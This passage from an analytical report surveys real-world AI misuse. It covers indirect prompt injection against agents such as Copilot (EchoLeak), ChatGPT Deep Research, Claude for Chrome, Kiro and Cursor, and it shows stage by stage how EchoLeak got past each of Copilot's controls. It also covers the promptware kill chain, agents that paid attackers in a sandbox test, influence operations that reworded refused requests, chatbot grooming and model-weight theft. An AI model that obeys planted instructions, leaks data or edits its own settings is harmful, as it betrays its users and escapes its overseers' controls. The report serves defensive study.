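Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest criminal scheme. Someone set up a website with fake documentation for a Python library and tuned it to rank high in search results, where a programmer's agent looking for help with the library might find it. They used hidden text and metadata to tell the agent that it could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. Buyers who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key. The site also showed the offer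 openly to human visitors. Zscaler found ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

The scheme's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but in larger amounts, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks. To test whether the hidden text could work, the company built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The payments took place in a sandbox, with no real money.

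A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to claim it was the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. An organization can apply this result by giving its agent the correct web addresses of its bank and suppliers, so the agent doesn't have to search for them.

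These companies' findings overlap, so adding up their cases would overstate the total. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a page with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site selling running shoes.

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums are developing and advertising them. Proofpoint expects attacks through calendar invitations and malicious advertisements. In August, Underhill (2026) also reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing such tools to target AI agents. The forum advertisements suggest that sellers expect demand, but they are poor evidence that the tools work.

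### EchoLeak, stage by stage

The best evidence that an attack can work on a real product comes from researchers who have carried one out from start to finish. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

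*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that begins with an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions planted in the email, and writes confidential information into the web address of an image. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends the address, including the confidential information, to the attacker.

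The attack had to get past a control at almost every stage:

| Stage | Control | Why the control failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier looks for planted commands | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Copilot collects material for its answer | None kept outside text apart | Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal documents |
| Copilot puts the data into a link | A filter removes links to outside sites | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
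| The employee's software loads the image | A list restricts which sites it may contact | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses |
| The employee reads the answer | The employee might notice something odd | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

Once the link filter failed, the attacker could steal data, but only if the employee clicked the link. Using an image removed the need for a click. The list of permitted sites blocked the image until the researchers found that the Teams service would pass on the request for the image.

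Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from incoming content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Those options address the second row of the table, but they give the assistant less information about the user's correspondence.

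Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a live AI system. Researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while it scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. Both scores measure how dangerous the flaw was, regardless of whether anyone was harmed.

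The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the AI service's own servers sent the data, the user's employer might have found no trace of the transfer in the browser or on the company's computers.

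### Four demonstrations in ten days

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work inside the browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real. Any other extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

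Another of the four attacks poisoned an agent's memory, the notes that some assistants keep from one conversation to the next. An instruction planted there can affect every later conversation, even after the page or email it came from is gone.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's monthly round-up, also counts four teams in about ten days and highlights flaws in two coding tools. Hidden one-pixel text on a web page made Amazon's Kiro rewrite its own settings file and start the attacker's tool server. Two flaws in Cursor let an attacker run code without a click from the user. A third let the attacker's program run outside Cursor's protective sandbox if the user clicked a link to review some code.

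The attack on Kiro came through content that the agent read. Adversa AI says this was true in every case, but the attack on Claude for Chrome required an extension already installed in the victim's browser. Training Claude to ignore planted text wouldn't have prevented that attack, because the fault was a missing check in ordinary software. Both products used the user's permissions to act on a command without checking that it came from the user.

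### Whether this amounts to malware

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name. In their view the injection is now often just the first step of an attack that works like malware, which they call promptware. They divide such an attack into seven stages. Against Fernhill's email agent, a complete one might go like this:

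1. Initial access: the agent opens an invoice that contains planted text.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to drop its safety rules, also known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model lists the files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the agent saves the instructions in its memory.
5. Command and control: the agent checks a web page for new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the agent copies the planted text into emails to other companies' agents.
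7. Action on objective: the agent sends out the supplier list.

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one included:

| Period | Cases | With four or more stages | With five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

No case had more than five stages. One five-stage case, Morris II, was a working version of the email worm that Greshake and colleagues had warned about. In another, researchers stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new instructions from a page they controlled.

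The scoring is generous. EchoLeak gets four stages, one of which is persistence, because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. An ordinary phishing email that nobody has deleted would also count as persistent by that standard. If waiting in a mailbox, calendar or document store doesn't count as a stage, the number of cases with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17. That is still nearly half of the 36 cases, which supports the claim that attackers can chain several steps together.

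Nearly all 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the rising number of stages mostly reflects what researchers have learned to build. The cases don't show that criminals are carrying out multistage attacks. Only two involve remote control through prompts alone. In several others, the injection only got conventional malware running on the victim's machine, and the malware carried out the rest of the attack. An organization's usual malware detection tools should therefore still be useful against some of these attacks.

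### Confirmed losses, and why they are hard to count

Only one of the 36 cases includes a dollar amount. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first real financial impact of promptware. But Freysa was reportedly a public game with the money as its prize, and the winner wrote to the agent directly, so the case is a poor guide to what a company could lose if its agent read an email containing injected instructions.

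The list ends in January 2026 and wasn't meant to record losses, so it can't rule out that companies have lost money to injected instructions. It is especially weak evidence about losses through coding assistants, which account for seven of the 21 most recent cases. These tools can run programs and often have access to passwords. In one demonstration, planted text made GitHub Copilot add a backdoor, or hidden way in, to a piece of software, and the change could pass human review. If a criminal did the same, the companies that installed the software might report an ordinary break-in and never learn that it had started with an injection.

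Some reports exaggerate. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in an OECD incident database, says that Zscaler documented financial losses, but the only agents Zscaler saw make payments were its own, and they used no real money. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writes that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks on working AI systems that stole data and credentials. Google had reported only text on web pages, and Forcepoint named no victim. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks and recommends the kind of data controls the company specializes in. Most of the other reports on hostile web pages also come from companies that sell protection against them.

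Other attacks probably go unreported. Google searched public pages for familiar phrases, so it would have missed instructions with unusual wording. It also couldn't see private email, which an attacker would use to reach Fernhill's agent. A victim may not notice an attack, since EchoLeak would have looked like a broken image and ShadowLeak might have left no trace on the company's own systems. A company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet.

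Researchers don't always have a reason to report what they find either. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed two kinds of injection attack on Antigravity, its coding tool, as "known issues". One could steal data and the other could run code. Google was working on fixes but would not reward anyone who reported another example.

### Controls that stopped or limited an attack

Few attacks have been confirmed, so the evidence on controls comes mainly from demonstrations in which researchers had to get around them. Narrow permissions and blocked links both made EchoLeak harder. Copilot could not send email, so the researchers had to send the data out in a web address. The list of permitted sites then stopped the automatic version of the attack until they found that they could use the Teams service to get around it.

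A single unsafe entry can make a list like this unsafe. In ForcedLeak, a demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce, the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy it for $5 and receive customer data there. Someone therefore has to review the list regularly and remove services that will forward a request to any address they are given.

Spending limits would have mattered in Zscaler's test, where the agent had none. Banker, interviewed by SC Media about the findings, advises against giving agents unrestricted access to payment methods and recommends human approval for every transaction. Approval also reduced the severity of the Claude for Chrome flaw, which was rated critical only when the user had switched approval off.

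Approval works only if the agent can't get around it. Brodt and colleagues list CurXecute, an attack on Cursor that bypassed the approval step and ran the attacker's code. Kiro's ability to edit its own settings file is dangerous for a similar reason. A company should keep such settings where the agent can read but not change them.

Patches worked best when the product ran on the vendor's own servers, as with Copilot, because one change protected every customer. When software runs on users' own computers, the vendor has to release an update and users have to install it. Adversa AI reported that the Cursor flaw involving a review link was still exploitable in build 3.9.8. A patch also blocks only the attack route that researchers reported. In August 2024, ten months before EchoLeak became public, another demonstration used a malicious email to get login codes out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

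## Takedown reports on influence operations that use AI

AI companies know far more about influence operations than about hijacked agents, because the people running a campaign type their plans into the companies' own products. After closing the accounts, a company often publishes a takedown report on what it saw. These reports are the best evidence of how real operators use AI, but the company can't track a text once it leaves the service. It has to search for the text online like any outsider, and some of what it knows about a campaign's results comes from the operators' own boasts.

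### From the plan to the progress report

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report cover nearly every stage of a campaign, starting with planning and choosing targets. Three Iranian state bodies had Claude produce campaign plans, manuals and databases of people to target. An operation linked to a company in Istanbul built a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It used census data and millions of voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies.

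Next, the campaign needs people who seem to hold its opinions. The Malaysian system ran about a thousand fake X accounts, and its software made each one behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it in the campaign. An operation linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition movement in exile, impersonated a real activist. It had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then chat in his style with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him.

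Operators also use the model to write the posts. A Kenyan operator asked Claude for tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

Translation and rewriting let a small team address many audiences. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, under the names of invented journalists. The agency used Claude to rewrite some stories with opposite political slants for different readers. Anthropic concluded that the agency's politics depended on who was paying.

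Operators combine several tools to make pictures and video. One in Bangladesh wrote a program that made Claude produce 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Claude can't generate images, so another company's model probably generated them. The operator turned the results into videos for rural viewers with limited literacy.

Influence operations also use AI for office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator at a radio station used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia. Claude also scored the staff's articles and recommended which employees to dismiss. The Malaysian system had dashboards that counted the likes and views its fake accounts produced for each politician. One showed a count in the millions, which Anthropic couldn't check and which a seller of influence has an incentive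 to inflate.

Some operators didn't need to create an audience. Four people used Claude to write articles and captions for Russian state media, which already had viewers. The people behind an operation traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its overview that the testimony was delivered, but says in its account of the case that it can't confirm it reached its audience.

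### A plan that ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. Takaichi had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan included hostile comments from fake accounts, accusations of far-right sympathies, and emails to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents.

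About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, next to memes about Takaichi that its models didn't appear to have made. Because the phrase is so rare, its appearance online is good evidence that the user was describing a real operation.

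The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, also had ChatGPT edit reports on many other "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in a single province. Others mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the teams ran on their own computers. The reports referred to over 100 tactics, many of which had little to do with persuasion. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, spread a fake obituary of one dissident, and posed as US immigration officials to warn another.

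Hardly anyone saw most of the posts. The YouTube videos about Takaichi had at most four views each. By the user's own count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The unit had no reason to understate its success when reporting on its own work.

The harassment may have done more damage. The user claimed that some dissidents had stopped posting. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, but couldn't confirm that false complaints were the cause.

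### A think tank made of copied articles

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel, and its website has listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies. The site credited one, by researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science, with the professor's photograph. An article about Germany mentioned a "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for a government of red, yellow and green parties, so someone had probably put a Slavic text through translation software.

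The site published its own index of national sovereignty, which flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. The stolen research made the index look like the work of serious scholars.

The users had ChatGPT write posts that promoted the site on five platforms and replies to real people on Substack. They told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. ChatGPT did not write the articles or the reports on the index. AI did only a small part of the work, but that part led OpenAI to the rest of the operation. Most of the posts got few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

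### How far a campaign spreads

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for investigators who can't measure changes in opinion while a campaign is running and often don't know what the operators want. Nimmo's example is a protest and counter-protest that the Internet Research Agency organized in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to the protest and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. We can't judge whether that was a success without knowing the agency's aim.

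The scale therefore tracks something visible, which is whether a message gets out of the community where the operators planted it.

| Category | How far the message has spread | Operations that OpenAI or Anthropic placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on them | French agency's fake news sites; Malaysian election system; MEK-linked impersonation |
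| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end); Rybar, a Russian network (top end); Iranian state bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; UAE operation |
| Four | Mainstream media | Central African radio; Russian-linked articles in African news sites (low end); campaign for a Russian "cult leader" in Argentina (low end) |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None |
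| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

OpenAI did not rate the campaign against Takaichi. By Nimmo's definitions it looks like Category Two, because it used several platforms and real users don't seem to have picked it up. Nimmo put Spamouflage, an older Chinese network with links to the same ChatGPT user, in the same category.

A high category doesn't necessarily mean a large audience. The Argentinian campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the campaign reached Category Four because regional news sites ran some of its articles. Rybar stayed in Category Three, although its main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers.

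Companies also apply the scale loosely. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. Nimmo's rules would put it in Category Two. The Central African operation reached Category Four largely through daily broadcasts on a station that Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, had reportedly founded. A broadcast on the operators' own station hardly counts as a breakout, though local news outlets also carried the material.

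*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticizes the scale for working badly on campaigns that build relationships instead of seeking wide exposure. The false activist's private chats, for example, could matter a great deal to the few people who received them. A campaign against Fernhill might likewise need to convince only one regulator.

### What the EU counts as an incident

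The EU's foreign service, EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

The EEAS defines an incident as an action that one or more actors carry out with specific objectives and an intent to deceive. Analysts identify incidents from the content and the methods used. They recorded about 43,000 texts, videos and other items, or roughly 80 per incident. Several incidents can belong to one campaign, so the sample probably contained fewer than 540 campaigns.

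The figure isn't an estimate of the worldwide total either. EEAS doesn't monitor every region or language, and it warns that its sample isn't representative. X accounted for 88% of the recorded material, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from other platforms.

AI played a part in 147 incidents (27%), up from 41 in 2024. A rise that large probably reflects a real change, although analysts may have become better at recognizing AI. EEAS still found that much of the AI material was poor and that the response from real users was weak. The targets included around 200 organizations, 4% of them private companies.

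### Cheap filler or better disguises

Researchers disagree about whether AI has made influence campaigns more convincing as well as larger. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that campaigns were producing more content, but that its quality was low. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes almost the opposite trend.

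| | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | Two Six Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Nine known operations | 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts a year for each of Russia and China |
| Selection | Public reports had already exposed them | Machine-learning models and human experts identified them |
| Platforms | Websites, video and several social networks | X only |
| Volume | Faster and larger production | Posts fell by half from 2024 to 2026 |
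| Quality | Bad grammar, stiff video presenters, template websites | More images, more languages, more human posting habits |
| Real audience | Small | Small, except for about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year |

Both samples are biased towards the conclusions drawn from them. Investigators catch clumsy operations more easily, so a collection of exposed campaigns will tend to look clumsy. CopyCop, for example, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI in the articles it published. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy could include only campaigns that had been detected, so any skilful ones that went unnoticed are missing from their sample.

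Two Six Technologies studied accounts that persist and left out throwaway accounts made to spread a single story, where AI-generated text might be most common. If X removed the most robotic accounts, the remaining accounts would look more human even if no operator had changed tactics.

The company also mostly infers the use of AI. Pro-Russian accounts now post in a median of six languages, up from two, which suggests machine translation. But a timer can make an account go quiet at night, so that pattern doesn't require a language model. The detection models had an average precision of 86%, so about one flagged account in seven was a false alarm.

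The two findings can both be true if operators mass-produce text for websites they control and take more care on X, where they risk removal. The findings largely agree that these operations attract little genuine engagement. Even Shadow Play, a group of pro-China YouTube channels with 120 million views, drew few comments that looked genuine.

Wack and colleagues could isolate the effect of AI better because they compared one site, DC Weekly, before and after it started using AI. They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published more articles and covered a wider range of topics after the switch.

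Notes from the model, left in articles by accident, show that the operators had AI score news stories for importance and then rewrite the chosen ones with a slant, such as cynicism about NATO. This let DC Weekly take stories from mainstream media instead of depending on a few partisan sites. The site's output grew and became more varied without becoming less persuasive.

Most of those articles were probably there to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that it could plant invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people shared that story, among them members of the US Congress, which would put it in Category Five. The story's reach would not have been visible in the average engagement across the site's articles.

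### Text planted for chatbots

Some campaigns may be aimed at AI systems instead of people. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, put out some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots. Researchers call this "LLM grooming". Planted text can end up in a model's training data, or a chatbot can find it while searching the web.

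In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a far lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Almost all the links appeared in answers about obscure details, and the researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

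They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters and for not publishing the full set. But five of their own 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and five more copied very specific claims from Pravda sites, so their test wasn't easy. They ran the test less than seven weeks after NewsGuard's widely reported findings, and AI companies may have reacted by then. With only 13 questions, a different selection could also have changed the result considerably.

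Based on the published percentages, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible connection to the network. The models could still have learned them from planted text in their training data, which this test couldn't detect.

Data voids and grooming can also work together, because a planted article has the least competition on subjects nobody else has written about. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit such gaps. Riddle sees no contradiction between the academic results and NewsGuard's. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is better evidence against the stronger claim that millions of articles can change a chatbot's answers on well-covered subjects.

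Little has been written about most companies, so if a property manager asks a chatbot whether Fernhill's lease checker leaks contracts, it may find only the fake accounts' complaints. A clear public page on how Fernhill handles contracts would at least give the chatbot another source.

Later tests don't settle the dispute. In an informal retest published by UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, questioned four related open models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten Russian wartime narratives. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to disinformation in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. These results are a reason not to rely on English-only tests, such as the one by Alyukov and colleagues, although the study didn't test for planted text.

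Developers can filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes excluding websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data. Excluding these websites doesn't remove copies of their articles on other sites, and it doesn't affect what a chatbot later finds through a search engine.

### How long a ban lasts

Operators often return quickly or switch tools. ChatGPT's refusal delayed the campaign against Takaichi by two weeks at most. According to the operator, platforms then removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. By November, accounts were posting the same memes under a new hashtag in more natural Japanese. The removals may have helped keep the audience tiny, though the posts might have reached few people anyway.

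The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Wack and colleagues note that several sites using the same methods appeared within months of the BBC exposing DC Weekly in December 2023. When Claude refused a request, some operators got further by rewording it. The Malaysian team, for example, negotiated milder language after Claude identified a document as political defamation.

When companies share information, operators find it harder to move from one company's platform to another's. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform after a ban, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. A lead from Meta helped OpenAI find the Russian-linked articles on African news sites, and Meta banned the operation's Facebook pages. One shared indicator can also expose a whole network. The French agency's 70 sites looked independent but used the same hosting set-up,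 and Anthropic passed on the identifier that connected them.

These are individual cases, and neither company says what share of banned operators come back or how long they stay away, so readers can't tell whether bans are getting more effective. EEAS wants governments to use sanctions and law enforcement against the intermediaries and service providers that campaigns depend on. That could also affect operators who run their own models, because they still need websites, accounts and money.

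## Stolen weights and trade secrets: case reports

A ban works only while the model runs on its provider's servers. Someone who steals the weights file can run the model on their own chips, and the provider has no account to close. The thief also gets the exact model immediately, without having to train a student model to imitate it.

Most of a model's safeguards, such as classifiers, usage logs and identity checks, run on the provider's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy still tends to refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, but a thief can remove this tendency with a modest amount of further training. A thief can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a planted text make the model more likely to obey it, then send that text to companies whose agents use the same model.

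A thief still needs hardware to run a stolen model. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so running it requires one or two servers with eight high-end AI chips each. A company or a government can afford that more easily than a disloyal employee can.

### Leaks of models that outsiders already had

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so the leak probably cost Meta less than it would have cost a company that sells access to its models.

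In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model and carried Mistral's watermark. Mensch reacted mildly and suggested that the uploader credit the company.

Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders. As of early December 2026, no company has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. A theft may have gone unnoticed, and a company that discovered one would have reasons to keep quiet. The known cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic involve other kinds of secrets.

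### Two thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took documents about the machines that train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The original indictment, from March 2024, alleged that he pasted the material into the Notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, and that this helped him avoid detection.

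While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to the US Department of Justice, he promised investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a Chinese company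 isn't the Chinese government.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus a day, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

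The Ding case is strong evidence of theft but weak evidence of commercial damage to Google. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Before sentencing, the defence also argued that Google had suffered no actual loss.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That is little reassurance to other companies, because the engineer still took thousands of pages over about a year before Google detected and reported the theft.

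### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. The complaint alleges that security cameras recorded him near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter it, and that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

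Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). Prosecutors say his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may include trade secrets. OpenAI believes he planted the device only a few days before it was found, so the earlier recordings must have come from another device or an earlier visit. According to the complaint, a bag he had left elsewhere in the building contained a second recorder.

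Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that a judge agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, and that jury selection should begin on 20 January. The allegations remain unproven, and the defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his home country.

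OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone couldn't record a weights file, but an engineer can explain a training method in one meeting, and knowing which method works could save a rival months of failed experiments.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, through third-party business software (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages among the material the agents reached.

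Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic then accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

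Each company benefits if people believe its version. A famous target brings a security start-up customers, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) links Cathedral to Musk, whose AI business competes with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust its security.

The intrusion is good evidence that a leading AI company's office software can be a weak point. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, since reaching sales records doesn't test the controls on the servers that hold a model. Still, pay records and internal messages could help a more serious thief identify employees who have access to the weights and might accept a bribe.

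### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference on protecting weights, describes 38 routes of attack. A thief might use stolen passwords, exploit a software flaw, tamper with a supplier's product, enter the building, or bribe or threaten an employee. With so many routes, one strong control is of little use if the others are weak.

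RAND sets out five security levels, defined by the attacker that each should usually be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

Ding's theft falls under SL3 because he already had a laptop and a password. RAND thought that companies could not reach SL5 in 2024 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

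### How long a terabyte takes to leave

RAND recommends hardening the interfaces through which weights could leave. An outbound limit caps how fast data can flow out of the servers that hold the weights. Because a model is much larger than its answers, the limit can slow the theft of weights while still letting answers through.

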